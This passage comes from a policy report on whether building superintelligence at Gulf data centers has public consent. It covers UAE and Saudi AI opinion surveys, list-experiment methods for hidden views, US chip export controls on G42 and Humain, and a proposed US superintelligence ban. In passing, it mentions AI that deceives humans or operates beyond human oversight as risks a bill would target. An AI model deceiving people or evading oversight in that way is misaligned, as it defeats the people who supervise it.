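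If everyone is included, there is still the question of how much each person's answer should count. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö distinguishes an equal say for everyone affected from a say in proportion to what each person has at stake. The two are much the same for the risk of human extinction, since everyone could lose their life, but they differ for the economic effects. If AI replaces low-skilled foreign workers while citizens share in the profits, as Alexander expects, the workers and their families have more to lose than the citizens whose opinion would count under the membership rule. Workers in Saudi Arabia sent home 217 billion riyals (about $58 billion) in 2025, and many of the households that live on this money are in countries with no part in the decision.

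No institution could ask all these people, though there are proposals for worldwide votes. The difficulty of asking everyone does not give the people who are easiest to ask the right to decide for the rest. Supporters of building superintelligence can argue for dropping the requirement of public support, because a condition that nobody can meet amounts to a permanent ban. It would be more reasonable to look for evidence, even if imperfect, of what people in many countries want, including foreign residents of the Gulf.

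## What opinion surveys in the Gulf show and what they cannot show

Pollsters have asked people in the UAE and Saudi Arabia about AI several times. Most of the answers are favorable, often much more so than in Europe or the United States. But the questions were about existing AI tools. No published survey appears to have asked people in either country whether anyone should build superintelligence.

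### The largest survey

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the biggest study to cover both states. The University of Melbourne ran it with funding from the consulting firm KPMG. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. In the UAE, 65 percent of respondents were willing to trust AI, and in Saudi Arabia 62 percent were, compared with 42 percent in the United Kingdom and 41 percent in the United States.

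*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) reports still higher acceptance of AI, at 84 percent in Saudi Arabia and, according to its UAE summary, 86 percent in the UAE.

Both measures are weaker than they seem. The trust figure includes people who were only "somewhat willing". On the underlying seven-point scale, where 4 meant neither willing nor unwilling, the average was 4.8 in the UAE, 4.6 in Saudi Arabia and 3.9 in the United Kingdom. The acceptance figure includes people who accepted AI "moderately", which Gillespie and colleagues interpret as a sign of ambivalence.

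Three quarters of respondents in the UAE were concerned about harm from AI, and half had seen or experienced such harm. But 68 percent thought existing safeguards were sufficient, compared with 43 percent worldwide. In Saudi Arabia, 55 percent said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, and 21 percent said the opposite.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four topics: generative AI such as chatbots, AI that helps doctors with diagnosis, AI that helps managers with hiring, or AI systems in general. Each person read a short description and then said how willing they were to trust that kind of AI. A person's trust in software that reads hospital scans does not show what they think of a machine that outperforms all humans.

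### Who answered

Each national sample had between 1,001 and 1,098 people. They came from online panels run by the research firm Dynata, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires. The samples were therefore not random, and who joins a panel is a larger source of uncertainty than the sample size. In a random sample of this size, a result of 84 percent would have a margin of error of about two points.

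In the UAE sample, 82 percent had a university degree and 83 percent were under 45. In the Saudi sample, 74 percent had a degree. Men made up 68 percent of the UAE respondents, but this matters less because migration has made the country's population mostly male. People could answer only in Arabic or English, so a Bangladeshi laborer who reads neither had little chance of taking part.

Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples in emerging economies contain too many graduates. The differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, which is a good reason to believe that educated people in the Gulf trust AI more than educated people in Britain do. We cannot infer from this what the laborers think, because a statistical adjustment cannot recover the opinions of people who were never in the sample.

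The panel appears to overrepresent AI users. KPMG's *97 percent of UAE residents now use AI* (2025) takes its headline figure from this survey. Microsoft estimated that 64 percent of working-age people in the UAE used generative AI in 2025, according to The Nation's *UAE tops world for generative AI use as Singapore follows close behind* (2026). Generative AI is a narrower category than AI, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 33-point gap.

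It is also unclear how many of the UAE respondents were Emirati. KPMG's headline calls them residents, while the two-page summary calls them "Emiratis". The study's demographic table covers gender, age and education but not nationality. If the sample matched the population, it contained about 120 citizens, too few to measure their opinion to within nine percentage points.

### Other surveys in the two states

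*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries by Carma, a media-analysis company based in Dubai. The sample included 300 people in Saudi Arabia but none in the UAE. Carma asked people which of several emotions they felt most strongly about AI's impact on society. Worldwide, 33 percent chose trust, 29 percent excitement and 20 percent fear or concern.

In Carma's previous edition, published in March 2026, Saudis' excitement about AI was 20 percentage points above the global average and their fear 6 points below it, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. In a sample of 300, chance alone can move a figure by four or five points, so the finding on excitement is firmer than the one on fear.

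One of Carma's questions came fairly close to the subject of the Statement. It asked which risks of AI people considered serious, and 40 percent of respondents worldwide chose systems "operating beyond meaningful human oversight". But Carma did not ask whether people who considered a risk serious still wanted to take it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, reports that more than 80 percent of employees in both states regularly use AI at work. That figure comes from the Melbourne survey, so it does not independently confirm the survey's findings. The index also draws on a 30-country Ipsos survey that included neither state.

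In the index, more than 60 percent of respondents in the UAE expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, whereas 67 percent of Americans expected it to eliminate jobs. Many people in the UAE may therefore approve of today's AI partly because they expect it to bring work, an expectation that superintelligence could fail to meet.

Sample quality can vary even within one survey. *Our Life With AI 2025* (2026), an Ipsos study for Google, surveyed about 1,000 adults in the UAE through online panels and "river sampling", which recruits people while they browse other websites. Its American respondents came from a panel that Ipsos recruits by drawing home addresses at random. Differences between the two countries' results could partly reflect these different recruitment methods.

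Some smaller surveys do separate citizens from foreigners. AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues (2026) questioned 330 Saudi nationals and found that 93 percent used generative AI, mostly to work with text. Ipsos' *Spotlight KSA* (2023) covered 500 people in Saudi Arabia and reported answers from citizens and foreigners separately. The two groups gave similar answers on most of the six aspects of life in the survey. On one, however, 69 percent of citizens expected AI to make things better, compared with 54 percent of foreigners, so a single national figure can hide a real disagreement.

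Better data may be coming. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, explains that Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in its 2026 World Poll. The 2026 Gallup results reported so far for the UAE cover other topics. When asked about the country's problems, 19 percent of respondents named the environment and 12 percent named work, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE tops global list for public satisfaction, followed by Kuwait and Bahrain*.

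High trust in the Gulf also extends beyond AI. The communications firm Edelman gave the UAE 80 points on its 2026 index of trust in institutions, Saudi Arabia 73 and the United Kingdom 44, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE ranks highest worldwide in 2026 government trust survey*. People who trust their institutions may also trust the technology those institutions promote, or people in the Gulf may tend to give pollsters favorable answers about anything. The Edelman and Melbourne figures fit both explanations.

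### The question Americans answered

The Future of Life Institute's poll is an example of a survey about superintelligence. The consulting firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults by text message and through a panel between September 29 and October 5, 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) covers "superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is nearly the Statement's definition of superintelligence.

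Respondents first read this definition with six examples, such as inventing new technologies and designing better AI systems. They then read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could happen in months or even weeks, and that supporters and critics disagreed about whether to take that step. Respondents also rated possible benefits and risks as reasons for or against development.

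The result that campaigners quote comes from a question on how superhuman AI "should be developed". Bryson Gillette sorted the answers into groups:

| Position on superhuman AI | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30 percent |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 34 percent |
| Ambiguous | 16 percent |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16 percent |

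The first two rows make up the 64 percent whom Hardin describes as wanting to wait for scientific agreement on safety, but nearly half of them would not want superhuman AI even then. If scientists proved superintelligence safe tomorrow and nobody changed their mind about anything else, 30 percent of Americans would still be opposed. Support would be between 50 and 70 percent, depending on the people with ambiguous or no opinions. It is doubtful that 50 percent would meet the condition of "strong" public support.

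Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that the 5 percent whom Tegmark set apart wanted development "as quickly as possible". The other 11 percent in the last row preferred normal business processes, which would also allow companies to go ahead. Supporters therefore made up about 16 percent, roughly three times the 5 percent figure but still a small minority.

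A group campaigning for a ban paid for the poll, and thinking about human extinction just before giving an opinion may make people more cautious. But the respondents also rated attractive benefits, and two thirds considered solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

Americans' attitudes to present AI tools can also differ widely from their attitudes to superintelligence. In the Melbourne study, 41 percent of Americans were willing to trust AI, but in Bryson Gillette's poll only 16 percent supported developing superhuman AI under current conditions. The surveys used different samples and questions, so the 25-point gap is only a rough guide. The gap in the Gulf could be smaller, since Americans who used AI every day were among those most open to unrestricted development, or larger, if many people there have never heard the arguments against superintelligence.

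International polls have not supplied the missing data on Gulf opinion. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, none of them in the Gulf. Slightly more than one in three people named the development of AI as one of their main worries for the next five years.

### Hidden objections and how to count them

Even a survey that asked the right question might not get honest answers. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for when people state a preference they do not hold because telling the truth seems too risky. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, where people have gone to prison for online posts, respondents may reasonably wonder who will see their answers, and a promise of anonymity does not help much if the panel company has their names and email addresses.

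Some evidence suggests that people in the Gulf give pollsters unwelcome answers about AI. In a 2023 survey of workers by the accounting firm PwC, only 39 percent of respondents in the UAE and 41 percent in Saudi Arabia viewed AI favorably, according to The Week's *Why GCC countries saw sharp rise in AI optimism in 2025* (2026). Both governments were already promoting AI heavily, so respondents who were mainly trying to please the authorities would have been more enthusiastic. But an opinion about AI at the office is fairly safe to give, and a question about Humain, which the crown prince chairs, would be more sensitive.

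A list experiment is one way to find out how many people are hiding their views. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group sees a few harmless statements, perhaps four, on topics such as road safety and school sports. Each person reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. The second group sees the same four statements and a sensitive one, such as "Companies should be allowed to build AI that is better than humans at everything." Since the groups are otherwise alike, any difference in the average count must come from the added statement. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 50 percent of people agree with the sensitive one.

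Nobody can tell from an answer of "three" what that person thinks about AI. Agreeing with all five statements or none of them would reveal the person's view, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject. They also ask the sensitive question directly, usually of the first group, and compare the two estimates.

Results from other authoritarian states vary a good deal. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 to estimate support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 percent. This was within ten points of what people said when asked directly, so most of his popularity at the time was genuine. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found far more concealment in China, where support for the Communist Party was above 90 percent when people were asked directly but between 50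 and 70 percent in list experiments.

### What Saudis thought other Saudis thought

*Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, describes the best-known experiment on hidden opinion in Saudi Arabia. The researchers brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 people from the same neighborhoods, and asked each man privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87 percent said yes. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the best guess, and nearly three quarters guessed too low.

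The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. A few months later, 16 percent of the wives of men who had heard it had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives.

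This experiment is encouraging for pollsters, since Saudi men were willing to give an opinion that they believed most of their neighbors rejected. It is also another reason not to infer much from silence. If Saudis can misjudge one another's views on a matter as familiar as women's work, people who dislike the idea of superintelligence might each suppose that they are alone. But the men feared disapproval from their neighbors rather than from their government, which wanted more women to work. Supporting women's work therefore carried little political risk, and the experiment cannot show how frankly the men would have spoken about one of the crown prince's projects.

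*Why Do You Ask?* (2021), by Justin Gengler and colleagues, used a representative survey in Qatar, another rich Gulf monarchy where most residents are foreign, to compare Arab and non-Arab residents' attitudes toward surveys. Arabs viewed surveys favorably, and more so than non-Arabs did, which counts against the common assumption that polling in the region is hopeless. However, people's beliefs about a survey's reliability and purpose affected their willingness to take part, so it matters who conducts a survey and why.

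### How much concealment would change the result

The Saudi acceptance figure of 84 percent can be corrected for hidden objections with a little algebra. Let *s* be the share who truly accept AI, and *f* the share of real objectors who say yes anyway. Assume that everyone who truly accepts AI says so. The people who say yes are then the true supporters plus the objectors who conceal their view:

0.84 = s + f(1 − s)

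Solving for *s* gives:

s = (0.84 − f) / (1 − f)

If half of the objectors conceal their view (*f* = 0.5), true acceptance is 68 percent. If 70 percent do, it is 47 percent. The headline result would be wrong about which side is larger only if more than 68 percent of objectors concealed their view.

The table shows that the trust figures are much more fragile. In it, *f* is the share of people without trust (including those who are neutral) who claim to have it.

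| Share concealing their view (f) | True acceptance, Saudi Arabia | True trust, UAE | True trust, Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 percent | 65 percent | 62 percent |
| 0.25 | 79 percent | 53 percent | 49 percent |
| 0.5 | 68 percent | 30 percent | 24 percent |
| 0.7 | 47 percent | Impossible | Impossible |

The last two entries are impossible because concealment on that scale would make at least 70 percent of respondents appear to trust AI even if nobody did.

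Nobody has measured *f* for AI in the Gulf, but the other list experiments give a rough range. The Russian result implies that at most about half of Putin's opponents claimed to support him. If direct support in China was 90 percent, between two thirds and four fifths of the Communist Party's opponents claimed to support it. Applied to the Saudi answers about AI, the Russian rate would put true acceptance at 68 percent or more, and the Chinese rates would put it between 20 and 52 percent. Opposing a ruler is much more dangerous than disliking a chatbot, so *f* for the Melbourne question is probably well below these values, and most Saudis on the panel probably accept AI. On a question about state data centers or superintelligence, *f* could be considerably higher.

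The formula cannot correct for the wrong sample or the wrong question. Even if every respondent answered honestly, the 84 percent figure would still measure what a mostly educated online panel thinks of current AI tools.

### A survey that could be informative

A better survey would need samples of citizens and foreign residents that are each large enough to report separately. Researchers could call mobile numbers at random, since nearly every worker has a phone, and interview people in Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Nepali, Malayalam and Tagalog as well as Arabic and English. They would also have to let workers choose when to talk, because workers are unlikely to answer frankly beside a supervisor or in a crowded dormitory.

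The description of superintelligence would need careful testing. Before its World Poll, Gallup interviewed 48 people at length in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and Lau and Nugroho report that most of them took "AI" to mean chatbots. An abstract definition confused them, but examples helped. People who had never used AI often had reasoned opinions about it, so the survey need not be limited to users. Many interviewees felt both hope and worry and resisted choosing between them. A Gulf questionnaire should therefore describe concretely what superintelligence might do, and ask about benefits and dangers separately.

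Surveys should ask separately whether respondents accept the AI tools available now, whether their country should host large data centers for foreign companies, and whether anyone should build superintelligence. For the last question, the American answer options would work reasonably well, with a follow-up for those who want to wait: "If scientists agreed that it was safe, would you then want it?" Pollsters should use the same wording in the United States and several other countries, so that differences between countries don't come from how the questions were worded.

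A list experiment should accompany the direct question on superintelligence, and it would account for much of the survey's cost. People's counts typically vary by about one statement, so two groups of 500 give a margin of error of around 12 points, which is too wide to be very useful. Two groups of 3,000 would reduce it to about 5 points, but surveying citizens and foreigners separately at that size would take 12,000 interviews in each country, twelve times the size of the Melbourne samples. Groups of 1,500 would halve the cost and give a margin of about 7 points, enough to detect concealment as large as in China.

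Two cheaper additions would help interpret the answers. Following Bursztyn and colleagues, interviewers could ask respondents to guess what others in their city think, which would show whether objectors believe they are alone. They could also tell a random half of respondents that the government supports the data centers before asking their opinion. If approval were much higher in that half than in the other, some of that approval would be deference to the rulers, sincere or not.

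Such a survey would probably need official permission in both countries, and either government could ask, as a condition, to see the results before publication. The researchers should therefore publish the questionnaire and analysis plan before they start, and commit to releasing the results whatever they are. They should also delete phone numbers as soon as the interviews are complete. A university with no stake in the data centers would be a better sponsor than Humain, G42, OpenAI or the Future of Life Institute, which has already said what answer it hopes for.

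## How US export controls have set conditions on Gulf compute

No government has required a survey like that before letting anyone build data centers in the Gulf. The United States has set other conditions. It can do this because G42 and Humain want American chips, and American law restricts who may have them.

### How an export license works

A company that wants to send advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia applies for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. The application names the buyer and the expected users. The bureau can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as regular reports on where the chips are. Whether a seller has to apply depends largely on which group the bureau has put the destination country in. The D groups contain countries that raise particular concerns, such as missile development, while group A:5 consists mostly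 of close allies.

The bureau's authority continues after a chip leaves the United States. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so a licensed buyer in Riyadh could need American permission to sell its chips to another company in the city. According to the law firm Covington, the regulations cover advanced AI chips produced anywhere in the world if they have a sufficient American connection. They can therefore apply to Nvidia's AI chips, most of which are made by a Taiwanese company, even if the chips never enter the United States. A foreign buyer who breaks the rules risks losing access to further chips, which may matter more to a data center company than a fine.

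These rules control where chips go, however, so they don't cover customers who rent computing time over a network. The bureau can partly fill this gap with license conditions that make the buyer promise not to serve certain customers. According to Just Security, American limits on remote access from China to Emirati data centers came from such conditions.

### China and the Microsoft agreement

In 2022 American intelligence agencies learned that technology from G42 had reached the Chinese company Huawei and helped extend the range of China's air-to-air missiles, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Middle East Eye. *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025) describes how the Biden administration limited sales of chips to third countries that might pass them on to China.

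G42 cut its ties with Chinese firms in November 2023 and removed Huawei equipment from its operations. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. G42 moved computing work onto Microsoft's cloud and gave Microsoft the right to audit its use of the technology, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). Microsoft said a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments backed the deal. This left part of the supervision to a private investor that had some reason to be lenient, because it stood to gain from G42's success.

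Some American politicians doubt that G42 fully broke with China. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale* cites reporting that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. But Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had severed its Chinese ties.

### A withdrawn rule and two approvals

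In January 2025, during its final days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The first tier could buy unlimited chips, the second, which included the UAE, could buy up to a cap, and the third could buy none. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It had not formally repealed the rule by July 2026, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement.

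Trump was in the Gulf that same week in May. A preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The White House said the UAE had promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion", according to The Cipher Brief. But older rules still required a license for every sale of such chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and the licenses were slow to arrive. American officials worried about China and about selling directly to a company owned by Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Middle East Eye.

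The first licenses under the new agreement, in October 2025, covered only American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle, and not G42. They followed an Emirati promise of matching investment in the United States. On November 19, the US approved up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain. That maximum was about a third of G42's yearly share under the May agreement, and less than 6 percent of the 600,000 chips Humain had spoken of over three years.

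The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said the department would monitor compliance, but it did not describe the requirements. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the department in a memo to publish them, mainly so that chipmakers and data center companies would know what to expect. Publishing them could also have helped people living near the data centers.

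### The monitoring promised to Washington

G42 calls its controls the Regulated Technology Environment. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes the measures the company was using to persuade the US government. G42 said it bought hardware only from Western countries, encrypted the computing systems, and physically separated them from the cameras and cooling equipment, which an intruder might otherwise use to get in. It screened customers, workers and visitors, and barred Chinese nationals from working in the data centers.

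G42 also keeps detailed records of activity inside the buildings to reassure American officials about China. Sudden changes in computing load might show that a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. A government that wanted public support for large training runs would need much the same information.

In February 2026 G42 went further, agreeing to use cryptographic tracking and verify end users' identities under what it called an assurance compute framework, according to Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*. Helberg told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the company would also build a "common operating picture", which could give American policymakers "total transparency" about any improper use of G42's clusters in the UAE.

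That was a forecast about a system G42 had only just agreed to build, and Helberg himself described the arrangement as voluntary. Senate Banking Democrats objected that G42 could define standards that suited its own chip purchases. Even if the system works perfectly, American officials will know more about Abu Dhabi's data centers than most Emiratis do.

### What the July 2026 rule says

On July 10, 2026, the bureau moved the UAE out of groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missiles) and into A:5. The UAE became the only A:5 country outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate their restrictions, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026).

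Membership of A:5 would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips, because the bureau currently enforces it by destination only for certain D countries that are not also in A:5 or a similar group. For the UAE, the bureau kept the requirement but added an exception. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a seller needs no license if "the ultimate consignee and all end users" are on a list of approved entities. For the most powerful chips, the bureau kept the requirement under the AI Diffusion Rule, which it otherwise does not enforce.

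| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No license | Expires on April 6, 2027, unless the bureau gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license | No end date |
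| MGX | License | The bureau "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Everyone else | License | May apply to join the list |

The Commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on an application to join the list, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. They are to consider American national security and foreign policy, including the applicant's record of following the rules.

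Commentators disagree about how much the rule changed. Just Security wrote that it gave the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the best American AI technology. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule "does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items" to the UAE.

Morgan Lewis's reading of who may buy chips without a license fits the text. Most state-owned companies would need one, as would a Dubai property company that wanted chips for its own data center. But the text supports Just Security on what approved buyers may do, because it sets no limit on how many chips they can import and does not make the exemption depend on security plans or reports like those required in November 2025. Just Security concludes that the conditions on earlier shipments no longer apply.

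The list also includes most of the companies that matter for the Abu Dhabi campus, among them G42, OpenAI, Oracle and two possible tenants, Google and Microsoft. The law firm's reading is therefore the useful one for an ordinary Emirati business, while "near-unfettered" is fairly accurate for the campus, at least until April.

The phrase "all end users" probably leaves remote customers largely outside the rule. The regulations define an end user as someone abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, which fits a buyer of chips better than a customer who rents time on them. Amazon could also hardly run a public cloud in the UAE if every customer had to be on the list. Under a broader reading, Anthropic, which is not on the list, might count as an unapproved end user if it rented chips from Amazon in Abu Dhabi.

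Some restrictions still apply to everyone. A company headquartered in China still needs a license to receive the chips, even through an office in Dubai. Covington also advises sellers to check whether buyers will train models for Chinese companies, because sellers may need a license if they know or have reason to know that the models are for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system would end debate within the administration about licenses for companies like G42. Those debates had caused long delays, but officials could also use them to ask for conditions.

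### Who is to own G42

The introduction to the rule says that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their place on the list. The note attached to the list is stricter, because it ends their authorization automatically on that date unless the bureau gives notice, and it makes no exception for companies that have become American. G42 may therefore need further action from the bureau even if it becomes a U.S. company.

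Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define "become US companies". It could mean incorporating in Delaware, selling more than half the shares to Americans, or giving Americans actual control. These would have very different effects in Abu Dhabi, since a company could meet the first two definitions and still have Sheikh Tahnoon as its chairman.

Emirati officials have indicated that they plan to make G42 a US company owned mainly by American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Jerusalem Post. In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to The Next Web's summary, another option was to set up a new company in the United States, and nobody had made a final decision. G42 would not comment. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already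 own part of G42.

If the sale goes through, the likely owner of the chips at Stargate UAE will be an American company, like OpenAI. Just Security expects this to give the American government more oversight of G42. The land, electricity and workers would still be under Emirati law, but American voters would gain influence over one more company on the campus.

If G42 misses the deadline, it will no longer be able to receive chips without a license. The rule would not require it to return the chips it already has, because the license requirement applies to shipments and transfers rather than continued use. G42 therefore has a good reason to import as many chips as it can before April.

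### Saudi Arabia still needs licenses

The July rule did not benefit Saudi Arabia, which is not in A:5. Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025, but it needs a license for each further purchase. American companies generally need one too to install such chips in the kingdom. At 35,000 chips per approval, Humain would need 17 or 18 approvals to reach its 600,000. Washington could attach new conditions to each approval, so it has more influence over future Saudi data centers than over the next building in Abu Dhabi.

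This difference may not last. Just Security doubts that a rule favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel is sustainable, and Morgan Lewis expects the rule to serve as a template for other Gulf states. But Saudi Arabia has a weaker case on the grounds the department gave for the UAE, which included the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its help in the war with Iran.

### What Washington has asked for

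The published conditions and promises concern keeping chips and computing away from China, protecting the data centers, investing in the United States and, for G42, becoming American. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI construction with investment in American data centers. None of the published terms addresses whether Emiratis, Saudis or foreign residents consent.

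Some of the terms are still secret and could include a clause about the public. In a letter released by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026), two House Democrats who criticized the rule asked the Commerce secretary in August for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion, and what the UAE had changed to earn its new status. Their questions covered China, weapons and the president's business interests, but not whether the UAE's residents had been consulted.

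American export law has long restricted some police equipment as "crime control" items, partly because governments may use it against their own citizens. The July rule now lets UAE government agencies receive some of these items without individual licenses. That may make it slightly easier for the state to discourage objections to projects like the campus.

The American public had no formal part in the decision either. The 2018 law exempts export rules of this kind from the usual notice and comment period, so the UAE rule took effect on the day it was announced. Its official classification was "not significant", a technical category in federal rulemaking. The bureau estimated that it would receive about 50 fewer license applications a year, saving $950.

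A later administration could use the same exemption to restore the license requirement just as quickly, but by then G42 and the American companies might have hundreds of thousands of chips in the UAE.

### The cryptocurrency stake

A deal between Sheikh Tahnoon and the president's family makes it harder to accept that American officials act for the public, even though they serve an elected president.

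On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, a company linked to Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm. The family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, also owned part of the firm. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later. *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026) reported that as much as $187 million of the first payment went to the Trump family. At least $31 million went to companies tied to the Witkoffs.

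In May 2025, MGX, which Tahnoon chairs, also used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board, according to a report by Senate Banking Democrats. The report lists ten Trump administration decisions that the Democrats say benefited the UAE, including the chip approvals.

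Senator Elizabeth Warren called the deal "corruption, plain and simple". In February 2026 she urged the Senate to pass a resolution condemning the chip exports and calling on Trump to reverse them (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor*, 2026). After the July rule, she wrote to the Commerce secretary that the administration had reportedly overruled its career staff, who had warned that the technology could reach China. She also asked for any security analysis the department had done beforehand (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

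The White House denied any conflict of interest. Its spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said that Trump acts only "in the best interests of the American public" and that his assets are in a trust managed by his children. Bruggeman and Brennan point out that a blind trust typically has an independent trustee. The White House counsel said the president takes no part in business deals that would affect his constitutional duties, and Trump said he had not known about the investment, according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment* (2026). World Liberty called any claim of a link to the chip decisions "100% false". No official body has found improper conduct.

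The sequence of events does not show whether Tahnoon was paying for chips. If he was, he waited ten months for a modest first approval, and the October licenses excluded his company. The administration also had reasons for the July rule unrelated to cryptocurrency, such as rewarding an ally in a war and finding customers for American firms. But the approvals could still have been a favor, delayed because other officials resisted.

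Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, said that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, but "we've got no way to know that". This uncertainty weakens the claim that Trump made the chip decisions on behalf of the American public, because a large payment to his family from the man who controls the buyer gives voters reason to doubt it.

Even without the payment, the approvals would show only that an elected government was willing to sell chips to G42 and Humain. Neither the November statement nor the July rule mentions superintelligence.

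## Which laws and agreements could bind the companies and the host states

The *Statement on Superintelligence* creates no legal duty for its signers or for anyone else, including OpenAI and Abu Dhabi. Its public-support condition would become legally binding only if a legislature made it law, officials put it into a license or contract, or governments agreed to it by treaty.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have authority over the data center sites, while the United States has authority over the chips and most of the developers. None of the three countries appears to have a law requiring public support before superintelligence is developed.

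### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill now before the US Congress comes closest to turning the Statement into law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently prohibit building or deploying superintelligence, defined as a system that outperforms people in most fields or tasks, or that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. "Most" is a lower threshold than the Statement's "essentially all". An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set it lower still by including systems that only matched people across "a broad range" of tasks.

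The bill also covers systems that might lead to superintelligence. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use, because the sponsors described current models in their press release as able to automate research. This seems right as a criticism of the drafting. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a permanent ban on anything with a precursor trait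 could remove many current products.

The bill would ban developing, deploying, possessing or funding superintelligence, so it would cover more of the Gulf arrangement than a ban on development alone. OpenAI develops and deploys models. A company that stores the model weights for OpenAI might count as possessing them, and a fund such as MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor with a stake in OpenAI, might count as funding them. A company that only sells chips does none of the four, though the sponsors' summary also provides for export controls. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and that both reckless and deliberate violations count.

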